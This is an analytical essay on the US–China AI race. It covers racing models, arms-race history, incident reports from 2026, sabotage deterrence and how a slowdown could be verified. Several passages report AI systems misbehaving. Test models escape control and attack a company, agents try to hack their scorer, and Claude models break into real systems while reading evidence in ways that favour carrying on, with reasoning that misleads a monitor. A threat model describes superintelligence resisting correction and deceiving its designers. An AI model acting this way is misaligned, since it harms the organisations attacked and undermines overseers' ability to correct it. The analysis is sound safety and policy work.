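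Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council, took a softer line at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. He called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group that objected to his presence. Xue's description fits what is publicly known about China's policy on AGI. It fits less well with the Five-Year Plan that China's legislature had adopted less than two months earlier, which calls for the country to win the initiative in a fierce international competition.

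## Speed against safety: what racing does to the risk of accidents

Premise 4 of the race argument is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than moving too fast. The Department of War's January memorandum has the plainest official version: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In it, Hegseth does not estimate either risk or define alignment. The sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he might only have meant that offices need not all agree before they act. In a strategy for AI, though, the technical meaning of alignment is more likely.

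### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend, which is roughly how *Against racing to AGI* defines the term. Alignment is different from ability. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has poor vision, which a better model may fix. A misaligned system may identify objects correctly and still do something its operator did not want, and making it more capable may only increase the damage it can do.

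Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a model's goals into it directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* explains that in reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a model for results that stand in for what they want. A model that earns rewards when a program passes its checks might learn to tamper with the checks. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a model that behaves well there may not behave well elsewhere. Testing is also getting harder, since frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes act differently as a result.

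"Imperfect alignment" therefore covers everything from an office assistant that ignores a word limit to a superintelligence that resists being switched off. Premise 4 could easily be true of the assistant and false of the superintelligence.

### Tests that went wrong in 2026

Accidents during testing are some of the best evidence of how far developers can rely on today's models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its work on frontier models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

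In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. In each case, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The models broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise. One attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target.

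Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Researchers replayed the most serious incident and gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

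Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents do not show AI trying to escape human control. It believes that cutting off the internet as planned would have prevented all four. Newer models also did better. In one simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two of its successors. The assessment also does not show that haste caused the incidents, because a slower company could have made the same mistake when setting up a test.

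The incidents do show that developers can miss serious faults. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company did not discover a January incident until August. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but an armed force may give that instruction. A model that is careless about which systems it may attack could then damage a hospital or a company in a neutral country.

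### How competition pushes teams to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how a race can lead teams to risk a disaster even when they fear one. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

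Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it wants to win whatever the risk.

Suppose two such teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and both know it. The weaker team can score at most 0.5, by dropping all precautions. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.4. If it raised its safety level to 0.5, its score would fall to 0.4, and the weaker team could win with a safety level of just under 0.1. The weaker team would accept such a high risk of disaster because a success by its rival is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

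If the weaker team's capability is 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Capabilities | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 90% | 80% |

These percentages depend on how much speed a team can gain by dropping precautions, which nobody knows, so they are not forecasts. The more useful finding is that a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and that hostility makes both worse. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the risk falls when skill counts for more than risk-taking and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams.

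Their most surprising result is about information. The summary of the paper says that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas in the paper support a weaker claim. For two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
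| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. A team that knows only that it is weak will take risks in case its rival is stronger, while a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still win. The US and China could not return to complete ignorance, because anyone can look up how their public models score. Secrecy would also make it harder for them to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

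The model leaves out uncertain information, varying levels of enmity between teams, and decisions that change over time, as the paper itself notes. It also assumes that precautions always slow teams down, although the NSCAI argued that testing can help an army adopt AI sooner. It has no regulator who could require every team to take the same precautions, and no small accidents to serve as warnings, like the one that led OpenAI to pause some of its work.

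People at the leading companies describe a pressure like the one in the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that many of them thought progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and did not call for an immediate halt. A petition is weaker evidence than a record of skipped tests would be, but it still counts as evidence because the signers are the people who would have to skip the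 tests.

### The Manhattan trap

In its strongest form, premise 2 holds that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. The race argument is most urgent if this is true. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. They argue that people are more likely to lose control of superintelligence if the assumption is true, without trying to estimate how likely that is.

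An AI system that could defeat the armed forces of every rival could also defeat those of the country that built it, if its builders lost control of it. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, which would leave researchers very little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. A race shortens that time further and draws people away from safety research.

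Katzke and Futerman add that a country could keep control of superintelligence and still lose by its own standards. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A coup would defeat the purpose of a race meant to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman also expect a rival to consider attacking before the superintelligence project is finished.

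The objection that racing is a trap applies to Aschenbrenner's version of the race argument, but not to the more modest ones. Neither the NSCAI nor the Pentagon, in its memorandum, assumed a permanent victory. Recent evidence suggests that rivals can copy each advance within months. If so, a decisive advantage is less likely, which weakens both the case for racing to superintelligence and this objection to it.

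Even where the trap applies, it does not prove that a government should hold back while its rival goes ahead. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the US does not. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control would build, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman answer that both countries would still prefer that neither built it.

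### How people could lose control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* explains why losing control might be permanent. A superintelligence with unintended goals could harm people without hating them. Having more resources and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would have reason to resist correction. If it were far cleverer than its designers, it might deceive them, persuade them to leave it running or copy itself to other computers. People would have to find the fault before the system became that capable, and a race would give them less time to find it.

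The paper adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten teams judge whether a system is safe and nine decide to wait, the tenth can still build it. This could happen without malice, because the team most likely to go ahead is the one that has most underestimated the danger.

Each step is uncertain. In the 2023 survey of AI experts that the paper cites, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or higher. The paper also quotes a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. The paper argues in response that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses once were.

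The incidents of 2026 support only part of this argument. The Claude models stuck to their assigned tasks, so the incidents are not evidence of AI seeking power for itself. But Mythos 5 kept going despite strong signs that it should stop, and its written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which accepted that its environment was simulated. If that can happen with today's models, it is risky to assume that developers would notice a fault in a much more capable one.

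### Whether safety research can keep up

Supporters of racing can reply that faster progress also makes AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* fairly presents their argument that researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and that powerful models can do some of the safety research themselves. The improvement between Mythos 5 and its successors fits this argument. If supporters are right, slowing AI would slow safety research just as much and gain nothing.

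The paper gives two reasons to doubt this. First, much safety research consists of measuring danger, and a test that shows a model is unsafe achieves very little if the developer feels unable to delay the model. Second, if racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

The second point depends on how much safety work gets done in the time available. A race might attract enough money to double the number of safety researchers, or AI might do enough of their work to make up for the lost months. But companies in a close race have a strong reason to put their best people and most of their computing power into getting ahead.

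Some dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely. An aligned system does what its operator wants, even if the operator is a dictator or a terrorist. Preventing such misuse takes laws, inspections and agreements between governments, and these cannot speed up as much as AI research can.

### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner responds to these dangers by arguing that a country well ahead of its rivals can stop to make its AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him up to a point, since the leader in the example can choose four times as much safety without losing its lead when the gap is 0.4 as when it is 0.1. But the teams in the model start with their capabilities and do not gain them by taking risks. A country that got ahead by skipping precautions would first have to use its lead to do the work it had skipped.

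The American lead is also much smaller than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, and the government would have to be willing to use it up by slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner took this willingness for granted, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for aligning superintelligence. Trump has treated the lead as a reason not to share AI with China, rather than a chance to slow down.

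This reply is more convincing when the lead comes from slowing China, through chip controls or better protection against theft, but it then supports those measures rather than faster work by American developers.

### Whether the careful side should go first

Another reply is that somebody will build superintelligence, so it should be whoever would take the most care. Katzke and Futerman's example can show when this argument holds. They assumed that a Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, but a government might well think human extinction worse than Chinese dominance. The table separates the two outcomes and shows the results under two assumptions about how careful China would be.

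| | Chance that people lose control | Chance of Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|
| The US builds | 10% | 0% |
| The US holds back, and China would be just as careful | 2% | 18% |
| The US holds back, and China would lose control half the time | 10% | 10% |

If China would be much more careless than the US, the US should build, because holding back would leave the chance of losing control unchanged and add a chance of Chinese dominance. If China would be just as careful, the US should hold back, provided it considers losing control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. That judgment seems reasonable if losing control could end humanity.

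All of this assumes that the US could win the race without becoming much less careful. If racing raised its risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 20%, building would be the worse choice even against a careless China, as long as losing control was worse than Chinese dominance.

It is also far from clear that American developers would be safer. The incidents described above involved American companies, but Anthropic searched for such incidents and published what it found. A company that searched less hard or kept quiet would look safer than it was. In the summer of 2026 Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US (Willison, 2026), and he also signed the statement on pacing. The two positions are compatible if he wants democracies to stay ahead while everyone slows down together.

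### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that aligned AGI could cure diseases and greatly increase economic growth, so all else being equal, it is better to have it sooner. In a war, soldiers may die because their army lacks a drone defence it could have fielded a year earlier. This is probably the best argument for Hegseth's position, and it does not require belief in superintelligence.

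How much weight the harm of delay deserves depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. If AGI would bring a century of equal yearly benefits, a year's delay would lose about 1% of them. Where a mistake could cause a catastrophe that destroyed all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. A smaller reduction would be enough if we also count the people the catastrophe would kill. But someone who died that year of a disease AGI could have cured would lose all of the benefits.

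Most military software could not cause a catastrophe of that kind, so the calculation is different. A system that shoots down most incoming drones may be worth fielding with known faults, because soldiers can return to their old defences if it fails. An AI agent that can break into computers by itself needs more testing, because switching it off would not undo the damage it had already done to an uninvolved company's systems.

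## Whether rivals can hold back together

Premise 5 of the race argument is that if one side held back, its rival would not. This is plausible when one country slows down alone. Chinese developers are a few months behind American ones, so an American pause would give them a chance to catch up. But many people who want to slow AI down want the US and China to do it together, and a government that would never stop alone might stop if it could see its rival stopping too. Premise 5 therefore needs a reason why the two could not make or keep such a deal.

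### The security dilemma

The usual reason given for why rivals struggle to hold back together is the security dilemma, which Scharre saw in military AI. The political scientist John Herz, who named it in 1950, traced it to the lack of a world government. Each state has to arm to protect itself, which alarms its neighbours, and all of them can end up poorer and less safe even if none wanted to attack.

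Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours because a fortress can only defend, whereas a tank can also invade. AI is more like the tank, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. In cyber operations, that depends largely on how fast defenders install fixes.

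Jervis compared states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. Together they can catch a stag, but if any of them runs off after a hare, the others go hungry. The table applies the story to AI, with invented numbers for how good each outcome is for one country. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

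Both countries do best if they hold back together. But holding back alone is the worst result, so a country should risk it only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back too. If it could catch a cheating rival early and resume work before losing much, the value of holding back alone would rise from 0 to 1, and a chance of just over one half would be enough.

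Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so both countries race even though both would prefer that neither did. Premise 5 therefore depends a good deal on premise 2. If rivals can copy most advances within months, the prize for racing alone is probably smaller than believers in a decisive advantage think. But officials act on the prize they expect, even if they are wrong about it.

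### How far a build-up goes

Herz and Jervis explain why both sides build up, but not where they stop. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, tried to work this out with two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left side of each equation is how fast a country adds to its own. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds each country back. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances and ambitions, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no arms.

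The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs fear. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, *k* and *l* are both 0.3, and *g* and *h* are both 1. Then *ab* is 0.25 and *kl* is 0.09. Both countries stop at a level of 5, where the 1.5 added by fear and the 1 added by grievance cancel out the 2.5 taken away by cost.

If each country believes the other is twice as strong as it really is, it reacts twice as strongly to the same arms, so *k* and *l* become 0.6. Now *kl* is 0.36, which is more than 0.25, and the build-up never stops. Starting from 5, and counting time in years, each side reaches about 31 after ten years and 101 after twenty. Smaller mistakes are also expensive:

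| What the countries believe | *k* and *l* | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right about each other | 0.3 and 0.3 | 5 and 5 |
| Both think the other is 50% stronger than it is | 0.45 and 0.45 | 20 and 20 |
| Only one thinks the other is twice as strong | 0.6 and 0.3 | 15.7 and 11.4 |
| Both think the other is twice as strong | 0.6 and 0.6 | never |

In the third row, the country that judges its rival correctly still more than doubles its arms, because it has to respond to what the mistaken country builds. The equations also suggest that friendlier relations are not enough. Halving *g* and *h* would halve the final level in the first row but would not stop the build-up in the last one. To stop it, the countries would need better information about each other or stronger reasons to save money.

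Richardson's equations fitted the military budgets of Europe's two alliances before 1914 very closely, but he had only a few years of figures, and later researchers have had mixed results with other arms races. Governments also change their minds, which the model's fixed numbers cannot capture. For AI, the model's weakest part is probably the cost of building up, because AI companies can sell what they build, whereas battleships earned nothing. If that income halved *a* and *b* to 0.25, the build-up would never stop, even if both countries were right about each other.

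Mistaken beliefs are easy to find in AI. Sam Altman's talk in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" exaggerated China's effort, and President Trump's claim that the United States is up to two years ahead probably exaggerates the American lead. A Chinese planner who accepted Trump's claim would have to plan against a far stronger rival than the published tests show.

### The missile gap

The United States made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected American shortfall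 the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the real number of missiles ready for use at four, and the US already had dozens.

The correction did not stop the build-up. The US deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built so many in response that by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the US. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the US was far ahead, and some historians think this humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

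American fears about AI resemble the missile gap in that companies and politicians have benefited from describing the rival as stronger or more determined than the evidence showed. But anyone can test the leading Chinese models, which are only months behind American ones, whereas in 1958 American analysts were mostly guessing about factories they could not see. Most American officials also say their country is ahead in AI, while the missile gap was a fear of being behind. If Americans are wrong about China, they are wrong about what its government is trying to do with AI.

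Satellite photographs could settle the argument about missiles because missiles need launchers, which are hard to hide. They could also reveal a large data centre, but not a better training method or what a government plans to do with a model.

### A rival bent on expansion

This account has so far assumed that both sides mainly want safety. Jervis himself warned in a 1976 book that this assumption can be disastrous. A spiral of fear describes Europe before 1914 reasonably well, but in the 1930s Hitler wanted to conquer other countries whether or not they armed. British and French restraint gave Germany time to become stronger, and arming sooner would have been safer.

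Richardson's equations allow for such a rival. If *h* is 3 instead of 1, the second country builds up to a level of 6 even when the first has no arms. Supporters of racing can point to China's commitment to bring Taiwan under its control and to its treatment of the Uyghurs. They do not have to show that China plans to conquer the world, because American restraint might make a war more likely if Beijing would use a lead in AI to take Taiwan.

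This is a strong argument for defending Taiwan but a weaker one for speeding up AI in general. Cheap drones and anti-ship missiles would help Taiwan resist an invasion, while rushing a frontier model through its safety tests might do little. An expansionist government can also want some limits. The US and the Soviet Union each thought the other wanted to expand, but they signed their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons in 1972 because an unlimited build-up was dangerous and expensive for both. Chinese leaders who wanted to dominate Asia would still have no reason to want an AI system that nobody could control.

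### Whether racing could start a war

A race could also lead to war before anyone wins it. James Fearon argued in a 1995 article that a country about to become much stronger may promise not to abuse its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

Governments do consider such attacks but rarely carry them out. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. President Lyndon Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far riskier than either, because both countries can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. American talk of permanent dominance could still tempt China to take that risk.

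Taiwan makes the danger worse because its factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion would probably stop that supply, which American AI companies rely on. China would lose less than it once would have, because export controls already keep most of the best chips from it. But American data centres would keep running on the chips they have, so a blockade would slow American progress without ending it. A war over Taiwan would also be ruinous for China. Beijing's political reasons for wanting Taiwan long predate AI. Xinhua reported that at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on the island, and Trump said the US did not support Taiwanese independence.

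The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, argues that faster AI development could make relations between the rivals more stable. It might shorten the period in which one side could see itself falling behind and still have time to attack. Two countries that both had very powerful AI might also deter each other, as the two nuclear superpowers did. But the superpowers went through the crises over Berlin and Cuba before they reached that balance. Fast progress would give leaders less time to manage similar crises, and it would not make relations more stable if only one country got far ahead.

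### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any country would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that since every government knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

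Sabotage would begin with spying. A government that saw a rival getting close could then have insiders spoil a training run or send hackers to damage the chips or the power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that a small act of sabotage does not turn into a war. They also want governments to build large data centres away from cities. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice and respond. They think the US should keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and make more of its own chips.

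If MAIM worked, premise 5 would be false in the case that matters most, because each side would hold back out of fear of the other. Critics have doubted almost every step. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, in peacetime, over research that might not be close to succeeding.

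Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, asked how a government would know when to act. It could count data centres, but a discovery that made them ten times as useful might leave no trace outside the company. If the government waited too long, its threat would fail, but if it panicked, it could start a war over an ordinary chatbot. DeepSeek's success surprised both governments in January 2025, which suggests the problem is real.

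Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage would probably not work. Past attempts give this view some support. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the US and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed the programme. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor, Iraq began a larger programme in secret. A company that feared sabotage could spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its models. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence was still the best option available. They may be right that some fear of sabotage already exists, but it could lead a government to hide its project instead of slowing it down.

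Wang now leads AI at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked the industry and governments to hold back. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", because AI had begun to play a large part in building the next generation of AI and he feared this would move too fast for people to understand. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents.

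Amodei said that in that attack, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and agents tried to hack the system scoring them. He thought that within six to twelve months, a stronger group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Qubit reported this in *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief says it is time to slow AI development globally").

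Amodei did not propose to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

- **Outside evaluators.** Anthropic would give them nearly the same access as its own staff, including office passes and company laptops. They could publish their findings, though the company could black out sensitive passages.
- **Common standards among democracies.** Their governments and companies would agree on shared safety rules.
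- **Global coordination.** This would include China, and Amodei was sceptical that it would happen.

Altman wrote that he agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay but said there were details to work out, Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported. Four of the main competitors had now agreed in public that the pace was a problem. But agreeing required little of them, and Altman did not promise in his reply to delay any model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares.

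The plan also offers China very little. American companies would slow down only as much as their lead allowed, and Amodei still wanted to protect that lead by denying China advanced chips. From Beijing this looks like a proposal to keep China in second place. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling it an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. Amodei can reply that without a lead, American companies could not slow down at all. Both points are reasonable, which is why his first two steps are much easier than the third.

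On 23 September, hours before Xi arrived in Washington, the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley answered that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament". He accepted that AI carried risks, MeriTalk reported, but his phrase doesn't fit Amodei's proposal, because a slowdown that stayed within the American lead would give up no weapons and leave the US ahead. Stanley's objection would be stronger if nobody could measure that lead reliably, because a company that thought it had a year to spare might have only three months.

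His description better fits the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. A law of Congress can bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so the pause alone would be one-sided. Sanders has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause and a ban on superintelligence. Trump rejected the whole idea, calling opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and arguing that American restrictions would benefit China.

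Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, but he does not seem to have offered to slow down. The American government refused to propose a slowdown, so the autumn did not really test premise 5, and nobody can say whether China would have slowed down too.

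### What the two governments agreed

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. Both governments want this even though they are competing.

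The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using an existing forum helped the two sides start quickly, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks. Trump and Xi made the dialogue official at the Washington summit later that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes its purpose as exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. Besides the incident channel, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported.

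The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not behind such a break-in. One is easy to imagine after the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal.

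A channel between the United States and China helps only if they use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. This idea has some support in Congress. DiMolfetta and Robles (2026), in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, report that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said neither China nor America wants rogue AI agents in its water systems.

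The published results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November fell short of what officials had promised. A week earlier, Bessent had said the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations in general. Its account does not mention the channel or any exchange of testing methods. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

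Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

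Even if both sides keep it, the agreement may change very little. A general who orders an attack by a thousand drones is involved in launching it, even if each drone then picks its own target. Russia's V2U would probably meet that standard. The agreement would rule out a system that started a war by itself, but neither country is known to want one. The two governments give up almost nothing, which probably explains why they could reach the agreement so quickly.

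Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The China specialist Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the talks, a lead can help cooperation begin. The same confidence also gives Trump less reason to accept limits.

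### What verifying a slowdown would take

A joint slowdown would require far more checking than an incident channel, which needs very little. Negotiators would first have to choose what to limit. Compute is the easiest thing to measure because it needs chips and electricity. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration asked companies to report them. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run at the limit would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. It would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes.

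Satellite images can reveal a data centre of that size, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a company's account of its training against these records. They would also need to know where all the chips were, which would mean tracking them from the factory. Smugglers already move restricted chips into China, so a complete count would be difficult, and each government would worry about sites it had not found.

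A limit on compute would also weaken every year as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability in language models was falling about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a training run just under the limit would produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the limit was set. Research by AI agents is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down, but the limit would not cover it, because the agents use compute to run models that already exist.

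The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal too much. An inspector who could see how a company trains its models might learn how to copy them. Anthropic can manage this risk with outside evaluators because it chooses them, signs a contract with them and can black out secrets. The Chinese government would not give American inspectors the kind of access employees have. Chips that automatically reported only a few narrow facts, such as the size of a training run, might be more acceptable if both sides trusted them.

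Older treaties show that mutual restraint depends heavily on what can be inspected. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, watched crews destroy them and kept watch at factory gates. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it with a huge secret programme. Large data centres could be inspected much as missiles were, but new algorithms would be harder to detect because, as with biological weapons, a small team can develop them in an ordinary building.

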